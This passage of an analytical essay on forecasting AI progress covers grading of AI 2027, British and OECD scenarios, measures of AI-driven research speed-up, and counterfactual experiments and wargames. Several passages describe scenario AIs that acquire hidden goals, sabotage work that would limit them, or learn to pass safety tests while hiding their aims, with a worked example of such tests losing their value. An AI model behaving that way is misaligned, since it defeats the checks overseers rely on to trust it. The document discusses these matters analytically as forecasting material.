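Some of these results depend on how the prediction was made as well as on what happened. The group METR measures the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they first published, which contained an error. The speed-up of research scored badly mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025, rather than because progress since then was slow.

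The AI Futures Project put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged the results within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

An invented example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose seven predictions are about computing power and are all on pace, while the other eight fall into four other categories and are all running at half pace. The average over predictions is 73%, because nearly half of the predictions are about computing power. The average over categories is 60%, because computing power is one of five categories. In the real list, seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

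The forecasters preferred the lower figure because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. Their argument is reasonable, and the lower figure is less favorable to them. But deciding what counts as one category is also a judgment, and here it changed the result by 10 to 20 points.

The forecasters use this figure to adjust their dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the forecasters also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the dates moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030. They did not expect to be highly confident, even by the end of 2026, about whether this phase would begin in 2027.

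### The mid-2026 update

By mid-2026 the forecasters estimated the pace at 70% to 90%, again depending on the measures and the kind of average. Taken at face value, this is a large acceleration. At 65%, AI would have covered about six months of the story in the nine months to the end of 2025. At 80%, it would have covered twelve months of the story in the fifteen months to mid-2026. AI would therefore have matched the story's pace in the first half of 2026, covering another six months of it in six months.

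But the two assessments did not cover the same predictions. In the update, the forecasters dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would include the poor result on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Some of the rise therefore comes from removing old misses. A fixed list of measures, scored the same way each time, would have been less up to date but better for detecting a change in speed.

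Comparing the story's plot with events is at least as informative as the average. The forecasters judged their account of early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. Their account of mid-2026, in which China's leaders nationalise AI research and build a giant computing centre, was mostly wrong. As far as outsiders can tell, this has not happened, although the story was close on how far China's models trail America's.

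The American government also behaved differently from the one in the story. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department quietly buys more and more from the leading company in late 2026. In reality, the Pentagon had been in an open dispute with Anthropic since February, and the story's 2026 has nothing like the June order that made the company withdraw two models.

These misses are to be expected given how Kokotajlo and colleagues worked. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and there is no such trend to extend for a decision by a few people in Beijing or Washington. AI 2027 also warns that its forecasts become much more uncertain after 2026, when AI starts to affect its own development, and that the advances it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

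AI 2027's largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey its forecasters had chosen to measure attention showed no rise, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. One of them has since suggested leaving attention out of the grading, because AI does not improve faster when more people worry about it. That makes sense for estimating the pace of AI progress, but public pressure is one of the two reasons for the committee's vote in the slowdown ending, so leaving attention out would discard the measure most closely connected to that vote.

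### Five British futures without probabilities

GO-Science, the British government's science office, wrote its June 2026 scenarios so that officials across government could test their plans against several futures. The scenarios therefore give no probabilities and leave out any action by the British government. A department can add its own policy to each one and see whether the policy still works.

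The first edition, the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, dates from 2023. More than 70 experts contributed to it, and the authors narrowed down the possible futures in stages:

1. They identified five uncertainties that seemed both important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
2. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
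3. They compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
4. Experts voted for the five that were most diverse and informative.

The five scenarios should not each be given a one-in-five chance, because in the last step the experts voted for a useful set, which can include fairly unlikely futures. They also left out eight futures that had passed the coherence test, and any of these could turn out closer to events than the published five.

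For 2026, GO-Science kept the method, separated job losses from adoption to make a sixth uncertainty, and rewrote the scenarios. It scored each one from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty:

| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
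| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so the table covers a tiny fraction of what could happen. The scores are relative to the present, and even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially better than the AI of 2026. GO-Science replaced the first edition's "AI Disappoints" scenario with Slow Burn because it now thought AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

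Governments will make some of the choices that separate the better futures from the worse ones. The scenarios leave out British policy, so readers cannot see which of those choices Britain would face. GO-Science deals with sudden events separately, by suggesting that officials add a shock to a scenario, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event that nobody expects. For example, officials might suppose that one company gets ahead and its rivals never catch up.

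When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it treated advanced AI as certain and used only the last three in the table. This is a sensible way to test whether hospitals are ready for advanced AI, but it relies on a forecast that GO-Science had deliberately avoided making, and the department will learn little about what to do if progress slows.

### Signposts the British scenarios leave to the reader

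GO-Science names no signposts, meaning events or measurements that would show which scenario is approaching. It asks officials to work out what they would need to measure, and the details of the scenarios are a starting point.

Over the next two years, AI capability would be a poor guide to which scenario is unfolding. Progress slows only after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and the decisive advances in Transformation Economy and Take-Off come from 2029 onwards. An official who tracked only test scores could therefore see much the same results in 2027 in all four scenarios.

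Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, so measuring capability would not tell them apart even in 2030. They differ in what employers do with AI. In Augmented Growth, employers keep people involved in most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate most work that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Hiring figures and the terms on which companies use AI would distinguish the two scenarios better than any capability test.

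A more useful early indicator is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. GO-Science cites an estimate of about three months. In the Open Frontier scenario the gap narrows until most businesses choose open models, while in Transformation Economy it widens to around 18 months. If the gap grew to a year by 2028, Open Frontier would look much less likely.

Take-Off closely resembles *AI 2027*. Both describe an arms race with China, a leaked memo, and an AI system that acquires hidden goals in training and sabotages work that might limit it. Both also describe a small lead in AI that leaves an opponent blind and defenceless, and companies that pay people to record themselves doing tasks. The overlap is too detailed for the two to be independent, so a reader should not treat them as two groups of experts who reached the same conclusion separately.

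### Scenarios defined by what AI can do

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined its scenarios almost entirely by capability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help. If it slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities.

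Hobbs and colleagues score each of the four scenarios on nine abilities, including language, social interaction, creativity and handling objects. Each also has two variants with a different mix of abilities, such as AI that works well only in digital settings. They give no probabilities because they and the experts they consulted thought the evidence was too weak to rule out any scenario.

The OECD's scenarios are easier to track than the British ones because researchers can score new models on the same nine scales every year. Hobbs and colleagues plot the four futures using the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, one of the measures the AI Futures Project uses for grading. These measures leave out most of what decided the earlier cases in this history, such as who leads, who gets access and what governments permit, so two worlds with identical scores could have very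 different laws.

Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and considered it plausible that AI would plateau at about the level it had reached by then. GO-Science's scenarios, written in 2026, did not include a plateau. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks between March and October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a halt in late 2025. A plateau could still begin later, at a higher level. The trend shows how an indicator can rule out a published future, in this case within about a year.

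### What indicators can and cannot follow

Indicators track capability, computing power, revenue and adoption better than other parts of these scenarios. These four change through the actions of many people, and they leave evidence such as test results, power lines, company accounts and survey responses. For example, GO-Science can report that only about one in four British firms uses AI, and check next year whether the share has risen.

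Even these measures have gaps. The AI Futures Project could not be sure whether any company had trained a model with much more computing power than GPT-4.5, because companies no longer publish such figures. The gaps could also widen. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best model of early 2027 for its own research, and in Take-Off, publicly available models are around six months behind the best. Anyone who judged progress from public products would then have outdated information when current information mattered most.

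Other parts of the story have no trend to extrapolate. One is the committee vote in *AI 2027*, because the committee does not exist until a few weeks before it votes. If a real committee had known members and a date, observers could estimate its vote from the members' records and the pressure on them, as they did with Newsom's decision, but the result would still depend on a few undecided people.

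A secret decision is even harder to foresee, as the OpenAI board's vote to dismiss Altman showed. In AI 2027, China's leaders choose when to steal OpenBrain's model, and OpenBrain learns of the theft from an unusual data transfer while it is happening.

A model with hidden aims may also influence the tests used to detect them. In *AI 2027*, an earlier model, Agent-3, is caught lying less often as its training continues, and its makers cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden aims, and that an honest model passes a safety test 95% of the time. If a model with hidden aims passes 60% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 6.6%. If it is skilled enough to pass 95% of the time too, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, so the test provides no information about whether the model has hidden aims.

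Hidden aims may still be detectable. The researchers in the story make more progress with methods that do not depend on the model's cooperation, such as adding noise or reading its internal activity. Those methods also produce false alarms, so the committee can reasonably disagree about the evidence.

A trend can show that a decision is getting closer. In AI 2027, officials find AI easy to dismiss while it makes research two or three times faster. By August 2027 it makes research 25 times faster, and officials are drafting plans to seize data centres and to respond to an AI that escapes control. A reader who could see the speed-up rising from three to 25 would have good reason to expect a major decision about control soon. But the figures are identical in both endings until the committee votes, so they can't help the reader predict which ending will follow. For that, the reader would need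 to know who sits on the committee, what they fear and how many voters are angry.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The speed-up of AI research is the trend most worth following, because both *AI 2027* and Take-Off depend on it. In autumn 2026, the published evidence about it appeared to conflict.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that delivers models to users.

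Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

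The figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are compatible, because agents can finish many more tasks while speeding up progress only slightly. Suppose that tasks of two to four hours take up 30% of researchers' time, and that agents finish 46% of them without using any of that time. That frees about 14% of the researchers' time and makes them about 16% faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that better algorithms produce about half of AI progress and more computing power produces the rest. On that assumption, overall progress would be about 8% faster, which would be very hard to see in an index. The real effect could be smaller still, because researchers also wait for experiments to run.

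The two accounts from Google DeepMind are harder to reconcile, but they may rest on different comparisons. "No significant speed-up" compares 2026 with earlier years, while "a major factor" compares it with what would have happened without AI. For example, the index might rise by ten points every year, but without AI it would have risen by only seven this year because the easier ideas had run out. There would be no speed-up, yet AI would be responsible for three of this year's ten points. It is also possible that one of the accounts was wrong, or that the company was more cautious in a formal report than Kavukcuoglu was in an interview.

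Direct estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers differ even more. The AI Futures Project cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. It also cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own speed-up, with a median of two times. By April 2026 the average in Anthropic's survey was four times, while a newer METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its own figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

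A simple projection by Kokotajlo shows how much the date of the milestone depends on the current speed-up from AI tools. He subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no effect counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles every five months. He places the milestone at a speed-up of about 20 times, when he assumes a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Starting from his own estimate of two times in mid-2026, reaching it takes about 21 months. It takes 33 months starting from 1.2 times and 13 months starting from four times, so disagreement about how useful today's tools are can move the projected date by almost two years.

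More surveys would not settle how much AI speeds up research. *AI 2027* defines the speed-up as the number of weeks of research without AI that would equal one week with it, and a laboratory that uses AI every day has no weeks without it to compare. It could estimate the speed-up by withholding AI from a random sample of projects, as METR did with individual tasks. But as the tools improve, withholding them will delay projects more and fewer researchers will volunteer, so the speed-up will be hardest to measure if it becomes large.

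## Rerunning history in experiments, simulations and games

A laboratory that uses AI every day cannot observe how the same week would have gone without it, and historians have the same problem with the past. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in 1984 nobody expected Soviet reforms as radical as those Mikhail Gorbachev went on to make. Afterwards, American conservatives said that President Reagan's pressure had forced the Soviet Union to change, and liberals said that its failing economy would have done so anyway. Both claims depend on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, which nobody can observe, so neither side has to admit a mistake.

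History happens only once, so researchers have built small worlds that they can run more than once. An experiment with music listeners showed that very different songs can become hits from the same starting point. In contests set inside computer simulations, people and AI systems have made what-if forecasts that researchers could check by rerunning the simulation. Games in which people play governments and AI companies come closest to the subject of AI, but they give the weakest evidence of what would really happen.

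### One music market, eight histories

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts investigated why experts so often fail to predict hit songs. They built a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers.

Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it. The website randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Those in a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

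The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

The independent group's choices served as a measure of each song's quality. In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did in this group, and unpopular songs took a smaller share. The researchers measured unpredictability by averaging the gaps in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 8% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 2% in a third would have gaps of 3, 3 and 6 points, an average of 4. They also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times to see how much two crowds differ when nobody can see what others chose. The gaps between worlds were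 larger than the gaps between halves, and larger still in the second experiment.

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52 Metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

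Better market research would not have solved the problem. Even if a record company had known exactly how much teenagers liked each song, it would have made the same forecast for all eight worlds, and that forecast could not have been right in every one. The worlds differed only in who happened to arrive early and what they chose, which later visitors imitated. Someone who knew every visitor's tastes and order of arrival might have predicted the charts, but nobody can know that before the visitors come.

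The experiment also helps explain why hits look obvious afterwards. Salganik and colleagues point out that people who can see one another's choices agree more, so whatever succeeds seems to match what everyone wanted. A critic in the world where "Lockdown" came first could easily have explained its success, and would have seen no sign that it came 40th in another.

The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, reviews and conversations between friends. But a company that falls behind can fix its product or cut its price, whereas a song cannot improve after its release. So the experiment supports the view that luck helped decide which of several similar chatbots won the most users after 2022, but it doesn't show that such a lead will last. It also provides no evidence about whether chatbots would have appeared without OpenAI.

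### FOCUS: people forecasting changed worlds

The Music Lab experiment measured how much outcomes vary. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, wanted to know how well people can predict the effect of a particular change. Organisations often review a failure by asking what would have prevented it, but according to IARPA's page for its programme *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, hardly anyone had measured whether the answers are correct.

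FOCUS used simulations because researchers can run them repeatedly, with and without a change, and calculate the average difference. Forecasters read a report on one run, then predicted what would have happened if something had been different. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the four simulated settings used in the first round: the strategy game Civilization V with the computer playing every side, a spreading disease called PurplePox, a world of competing species and a version of chess.

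In one Civilization game, the Incas had become by far the strongest power by turn 500. The forecasters had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. Ezra Karger, then a doctoral student in economics, began with the 50 games his team was allowed to run. Each had six civilisations, so he had 300 examples of how large a population usually grows. His teammate Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, first condensed the 57-page report into about 200 words. They then considered the effect of losing the river, consulting players' forums and teammates who knew the game. They also considered that a weaker start might help the Incas, because rivals would attack someone else.

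Four teams competed. Karger and Rich belonged to the Good Judgment team, a group of 30 superforecasters. The defence contractor Raytheon BBN recruited members of the public in Dayton, Ohio, and accepted only those who did well enough on intelligence and personality tests. Charles River Analytics, a research company, used a five-step method. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) lists the steps as gathering information, generating several possible paths, visualising the problem, reasoning about each path and making the forecast. Students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University were the control group.

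| Team | Method | Accuracy compared with the students |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Past frequencies, short written summaries, separate forecasts before discussion | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Raytheon BBN | Eight steps alternating individual and group work | 0.37 standard deviations better |
| Charles River Analytics | Five stages designed to keep several explanations open | About the same |

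Good Judgment won three of the five Civilization rounds and every round of the other simulations. The simulated disease was the hardest to predict. The forecasters had data from one county of an imaginary island and had to estimate what early school closures would have done across the whole island. Epidemiologists who advised the team also made their own forecasts, which Barbara Mellers, one of the psychologists leading the team, described as "way off".

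These results show which groups did better, but not how close any of them came to the truth. They also leave unclear whether the methods or the people made the difference. The organisers had chosen the superforecasters for years of accurate predictions, and they might do well with any sensible procedure. Raytheon's result is somewhat better evidence that a procedure helps, because its volunteers had no such record, although the tests had screened out weaker candidates. Charles River also used a structured method but did no better than the students, so structure alone was apparently not enough.

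*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a later study in the programme, compared ways of combining forecasts. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 what-if questions. Averaging each member's first forecast with their revised one worked best, reducing the error score by 0.0066 compared with a plain average of the team. Giving more weight to people who were more accurate about the unchanged game increased the error score by 0.0019. Both differences are tiny and may be due to chance. But if the second is real, how well people, including historians, know what happened is a poor guide to how well they can judge what would have happened.

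### ForecastBench-Sim: AI systems forecasting Freeciv

Karger later helped build a similar test for AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. Its software plays a game to turn 60 and writes a report of about 300 lines, with tables of each civilisation's money, cities and technologies, and six maps. The AI system sees only this report and answers questions about later turns, from 90 to 270.

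Lee and colleagues use the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilisation called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast gets 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Other questions ask for a number, such as how many cities the Komi will have. For these, the system gives probabilities for a range of values, and the score measures how far that range lies from the true figure.

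The researchers build and score a what-if question in five steps:

1. The AI system reads the report and makes a forecast, such as a 40% chance that a civilisation will have more than a certain amount of gold at a later turn.
2. The researchers copy the saved game from turn 60 and change one thing in the copy.
3. They tell the system about the change and ask the same question again.
4. The computer plays the altered copy to the end.
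5. The researchers score both forecasts against what happened in the altered game. The improvement from the first to the second is the gain.

Suppose the system raises its forecast from 40% to 60% after it is told of the change, and the civilisation passes the threshold. The squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20.

The researchers tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine AI models in their main comparison made gains on both, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. Being told of a change therefore helped the models, though not very much.

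Models might also alter their forecasts just because a question contains an "if". To check this, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 questions with a condition that changed nothing. Its score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165, but it rose to 0.360 when the condition was the real switch to a republic. So the model was responding to the content of the change. A score of 0.360 is worse than always answering 50%, which seems at odds with the positive gains. One explanation is that the altered games were harder to predict, so a forecast made without knowing about the change would have scored even worse.

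Ordinary forecasts, with no change to the game, gave the following results:

| Question type | Best of the nine models | Worst of the nine models | Average error at turn 90 | Average error at turn 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | GPT-5.1 (0.220) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.313) | 0.205 | 0.264 |
| A number | o3 (0.283) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.590) | 0.134 | 0.639 |

The scores in the two rows use different scales. The models could read the reports, since they made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself. But on yes-or-no questions about turn 210, their average score was 0.287, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time.

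The number of technologies a civilisation would have was easier to predict than its money or cities, which wars and other disruptions can suddenly reduce. About half the time, the treasury at turns 240 and 270 was lower than the level forecasts had given it a 10% chance of falling below, which means the forecasts underestimated the risk of collapse.

All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. People also did poorly on such questions in a small trial. Ten participants answered 24 questions about numbers, and their average forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over all the options.

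### Why one rerun is too few

ForecastBench-Sim scores each forecast against a single continuation of the game. That is enough for comparing models over thousands of questions, but it provides little evidence about the effect of any one change. Suppose that switching to a republic raises a civilisation's chance of surviving from 30% to 40%. If researchers ran the game once with the switch and once without, with independent luck, the civilisation would survive in both runs or neither 54% of the time. It would survive only with the switch 28% of the time, and only without it 18% of the time. With 1,000 runs of each version, researchers could estimate the ten-point effect to within about four points.

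Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each position many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. The replays would also show the best score a forecaster could get. If an event follows from the same position in 30% of replays, even a forecaster who always says 30% will have an average Brier score of 0.21 against the individual outcomes. Without knowing this limit, we can't tell whether GPT-5.1's score of 0.220 is nearly perfect or poor.

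The real world presumably has such a limit too. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that AI forecasters have come close to the accuracy of the best humans, and discusses whether they will now level off, because people are already near the limit, or go far beyond us. Tests on real events can show when AI systems stop improving but cannot easily show why. For example, Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test in which AI systems research 1,907 questions about past events using a frozen copy of the internet. This gives quick scores, but each question still has only one answer, taken from the one history that happened.

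Reruns can also separate causes from warning signs, which conditional trees cannot do. In ordinary Freeciv games, civilisations that become republics may already be richer or more advanced, so their later success does not show that being a republic helped. Editing a saved game can make a civilisation a republic regardless of its wealth or technology. This is an ideal minimal rewrite, because everything else stays the same. But it shows only the effect of being a republic, which may differ from the effect of rulers deciding to become one, because their reasons for deciding might also change other things.

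Some researchers have tried reciprocal scoring as a substitute for rerunning policies that cannot be replayed. Separate panels of accurate forecasters estimate a policy's effect, and each earns points for predicting the other panel's estimate. Because the panels cannot communicate, their best strategy should be to work out the truth and expect the other panel to do the same. Superforecasters used this method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. On questions with known answers, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. However, panels that read the same newspapers can make the same mistake and still earn points for agreeing.

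### Playing governments and AI companies

Strategy games about AI use human judgment instead of a computer's rules. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and leading AI companies and decide what to build, whom to cooperate with and how to respond to events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

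Players in these games repeatedly had to choose between racing their rivals and cooperating with them, and international agreements emerged but then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered because an advantage in AI is worth little if a rival can steal it. Unexpected crises could sharply change the course of a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes AI races as destabilising and international cooperation as crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

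The AI Futures Project used its tabletop exercises as one source for *AI 2027*, and it offers on its *About Us* page to run an exercise for other groups. Because the story also drew on other sources, the committee vote in it is not a record of what players usually did.

There are good reasons to doubt that real officials would behave like the players. A player who halts a profitable project loses nothing, while a real chief executive might lose investors, staff and their job. Players also have only an afternoon or a day to decide, and no lawyers to consult. People who choose to attend an exercise about AI risk have probably thought about the subject more than most ministers, and may have read the same few scenarios. Even real officials who play don't face the voters and colleagues who would constrain the same decision at work.

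The beliefs of designers and facilitators also influence the result. If the rules make accidents more likely when companies rush, races will often end in accidents, and the players' experience will seem to confirm what the designers already believed. Similarly, when a facilitator has to judge whether a cyberattack succeeds, the outcome depends partly on the facilitator's beliefs. Races may be dangerous, but the games are not independent evidence that they are.

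The number of sessions is also small, so an event that never happened in 43 comparable games could still have up to about a 7% chance of happening in any one game. The games were not reruns of one history either, because the players changed each time and facilitators learned from experience. Organisers could borrow the Music Lab's design by giving many groups the same starting position and randomly varying one fact, such as whether a rival is two months or a year behind. That would show how the fact affects players' choices, though the players would still not be officials.

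One session can still reveal possibilities. If someone playing the American government in 2025 had used export law to take a model away from its foreign users, the other players would have seen a move that few companies had considered before June 2026. Seeing it would have been useful however often other players made the same choice. The player would not need to resemble the Commerce Secretary, because either could make the same legal argument.

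### When the rules can change

Freeciv has fixed rules, and simple programmed strategies control its civilisations. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting such a game may not transfer to a world of people who adapt to one another. Karger could run 50 games of Civilization to see what usually happens, but AI has only one history. Players of the Gettysburg board game had a similar advantage over General Robert E. Lee, because they could replay the battle.

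In AI development, the rules often change. Until June 2026, a company releasing a chatbot to the public did not normally need an export licence for its foreign users. A forecaster trained on the earlier period would have learned a rule that the government then changed in an evening. New technology can also change the rules. Reinforcement learning, for example, made the cost of a training run a less reliable guide to a model's ability. A simulation can include such changes only if its designers think of them, so it gives little practice with events that nobody has imagined.

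Some findings depend less on fixed rules. The Music Lab result requires only people who imitate one another and several products of similar quality. AI markets have both, so the winner among close rivals will probably be harder to predict than the success of the whole group. The advice to start from past frequencies and to collect separate opinions before a discussion doesn't depend on the rules of Civilization either. It had helped in contests about real politics before the superforecasters used it in the game.

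The evidence for transfer in the other direction, from games to reality, is weaker. Across 30 AI models, those that did better in Freeciv also tended to be better at forecasting real data, with a rank correlation of 0.43. But Freeciv scores had a similar correlation, 0.48, with a general measure of AI ability, so they may partly reflect general ability. The correlation with real forecasting was also weak for distant Freeciv questions, and distant questions are where planners most need help. It was strongest, at 0.63, for questions about turn 90, but only 0.17 for turn 210, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

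Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to expect that practice in simulated worlds will improve people's judgment about the real one. IARPA states that its FOCUS programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but the programme measured their accuracy in simulations. Don Moore, a psychologist at Berkeley, is sceptical because in his research people who overcame overconfidence in one field often remained overconfident in others.

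An agency could test this directly by giving a random half of its analysts several weeks of practice with replayable games. It could then ask all of them conditional questions about real events due within a year, such as how many countries will restrict a model if the United States does, and compare the two halves' scores on the questions whose conditions came true. The test would cover only forecasts about the real future, since nobody could score the analysts' opinions about what would have happened to OpenAI if its directors had explained themselves.

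## What the cases share, and a procedure for looking ahead

Nobody can replay the last four years of AI the way researchers replay a game of Freeciv, so planners have to learn from a few episodes that each happened once. In those episodes, outsiders could usually have worked out who would make an important decision, but rarely when. A planner can therefore start by listing the decision-makers and asking which of their choices would change the outcome that matters. Political scientists have been trying to use counterfactuals to think about the future since the 1990s, and planners can learn from their successes and mistakes.

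### The episodes side by side

Outsiders may not know what kind of event is coming, its date, its outcome or its importance. The table shows which of these they did not know in each of the four AI episodes, with separate rows for the two government decisions.

| Episode | What outsiders did not know | Who decided | What they could see beforehand | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Date, importance | OpenAI's leaders | Rivals had chatbots, and developers had used the underlying model for months | OpenAI's lead has lasted; attention and investment would probably have come soon anyway |
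| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | Date, outcome | Four directors, then the staff and Microsoft | The board's power to dismiss him, and three recent departures from it | Altman returned in five days, but three of the four directors lost their seats |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Date, importance | DeepSeek's leaders | The cost and design of the V3 model, published a month earlier | Nvidia's shares recovered; China's lead in open-weight models may have come sooner |
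| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Outcome | Governor Newsom | The deadline, his options, his record and the lobbying | California's rules came a year later and were weaker |
| Withdrawal order, June 2026 | Kind, date, importance | Commerce Department officials | Signs since April that the White House wanted a say over releases | The models returned after 18 days; nobody knows yet whether a lasting system has begun |

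Outsiders knew the date only for the veto, where the law set a deadline, but in nearly every case it was public knowledge who had the power to decide.

How long an effect lasted depended on whether anyone else could do the same thing or undo it. Several companies were close to building a popular chatbot or a cheap reasoning model, so different choices by OpenAI or DeepSeek would mostly have changed when it happened and which company was first. Only Newsom could sign SB 1047, and the legislature was very unlikely to override his veto. Only the directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could force them to reverse the dismissal by threatening to leave.

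Five decisions are too few to support a general rule, and all five made headlines. A planner who studied only them would learn nothing about dull decisions that turned out to matter, such as the clause a customs official suggested for the Treaty of Rome.

Famous events may also matter less than people think. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) examined the decisions that experts blame for the decline in relations between America and China. They interviewed 15 experts and sorted opinion into four schools by how aggressive and how capable each thought China was. They then estimated the chance each school would give to five possible futures, first with the actual past and then with four altered pasts, which produced 80 revised forecasts. None of these made a likely future unlikely. For the school most worried about China, the estimated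 chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years was 39%, and would have been 32% if Taiwan had spent more on its defence. If America had not fought in Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan would have dropped by only three percentage points.

Scoblic and his co-authors supplied these probabilities themselves from what the experts had said and written, and they call the work a pilot. Their method also lets the past affect the forecasts only through China's intentions and capabilities, so it would miss an effect on, say, America's alliances. Still, estimating how far a different choice would have moved the forecast is the right way to test any supposed turning point. Scoblic and his colleagues suspect that "hidden hinges" lie in mundane changes, which are easy to overlook because people who imagine a different past tend to undo whatever was unusual and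 leave routine decisions as they were.

### Turning counterfactuals towards the future

A planner who asks what will happen if a regulator says no reasons much like a historian who asks what would have happened if Hindenburg had said yes to Schleicher. In *The specter of irreparable ignorance*, DeMartino (2021) argues that economists are wrong to treat past causes as knowable and future ones as unknowable, because causal claims about either depend on invented stories about what else could happen. The evidence differs, though, since a historian can read what the decision-makers wrote at the time, while a planner can wait and see what happens.

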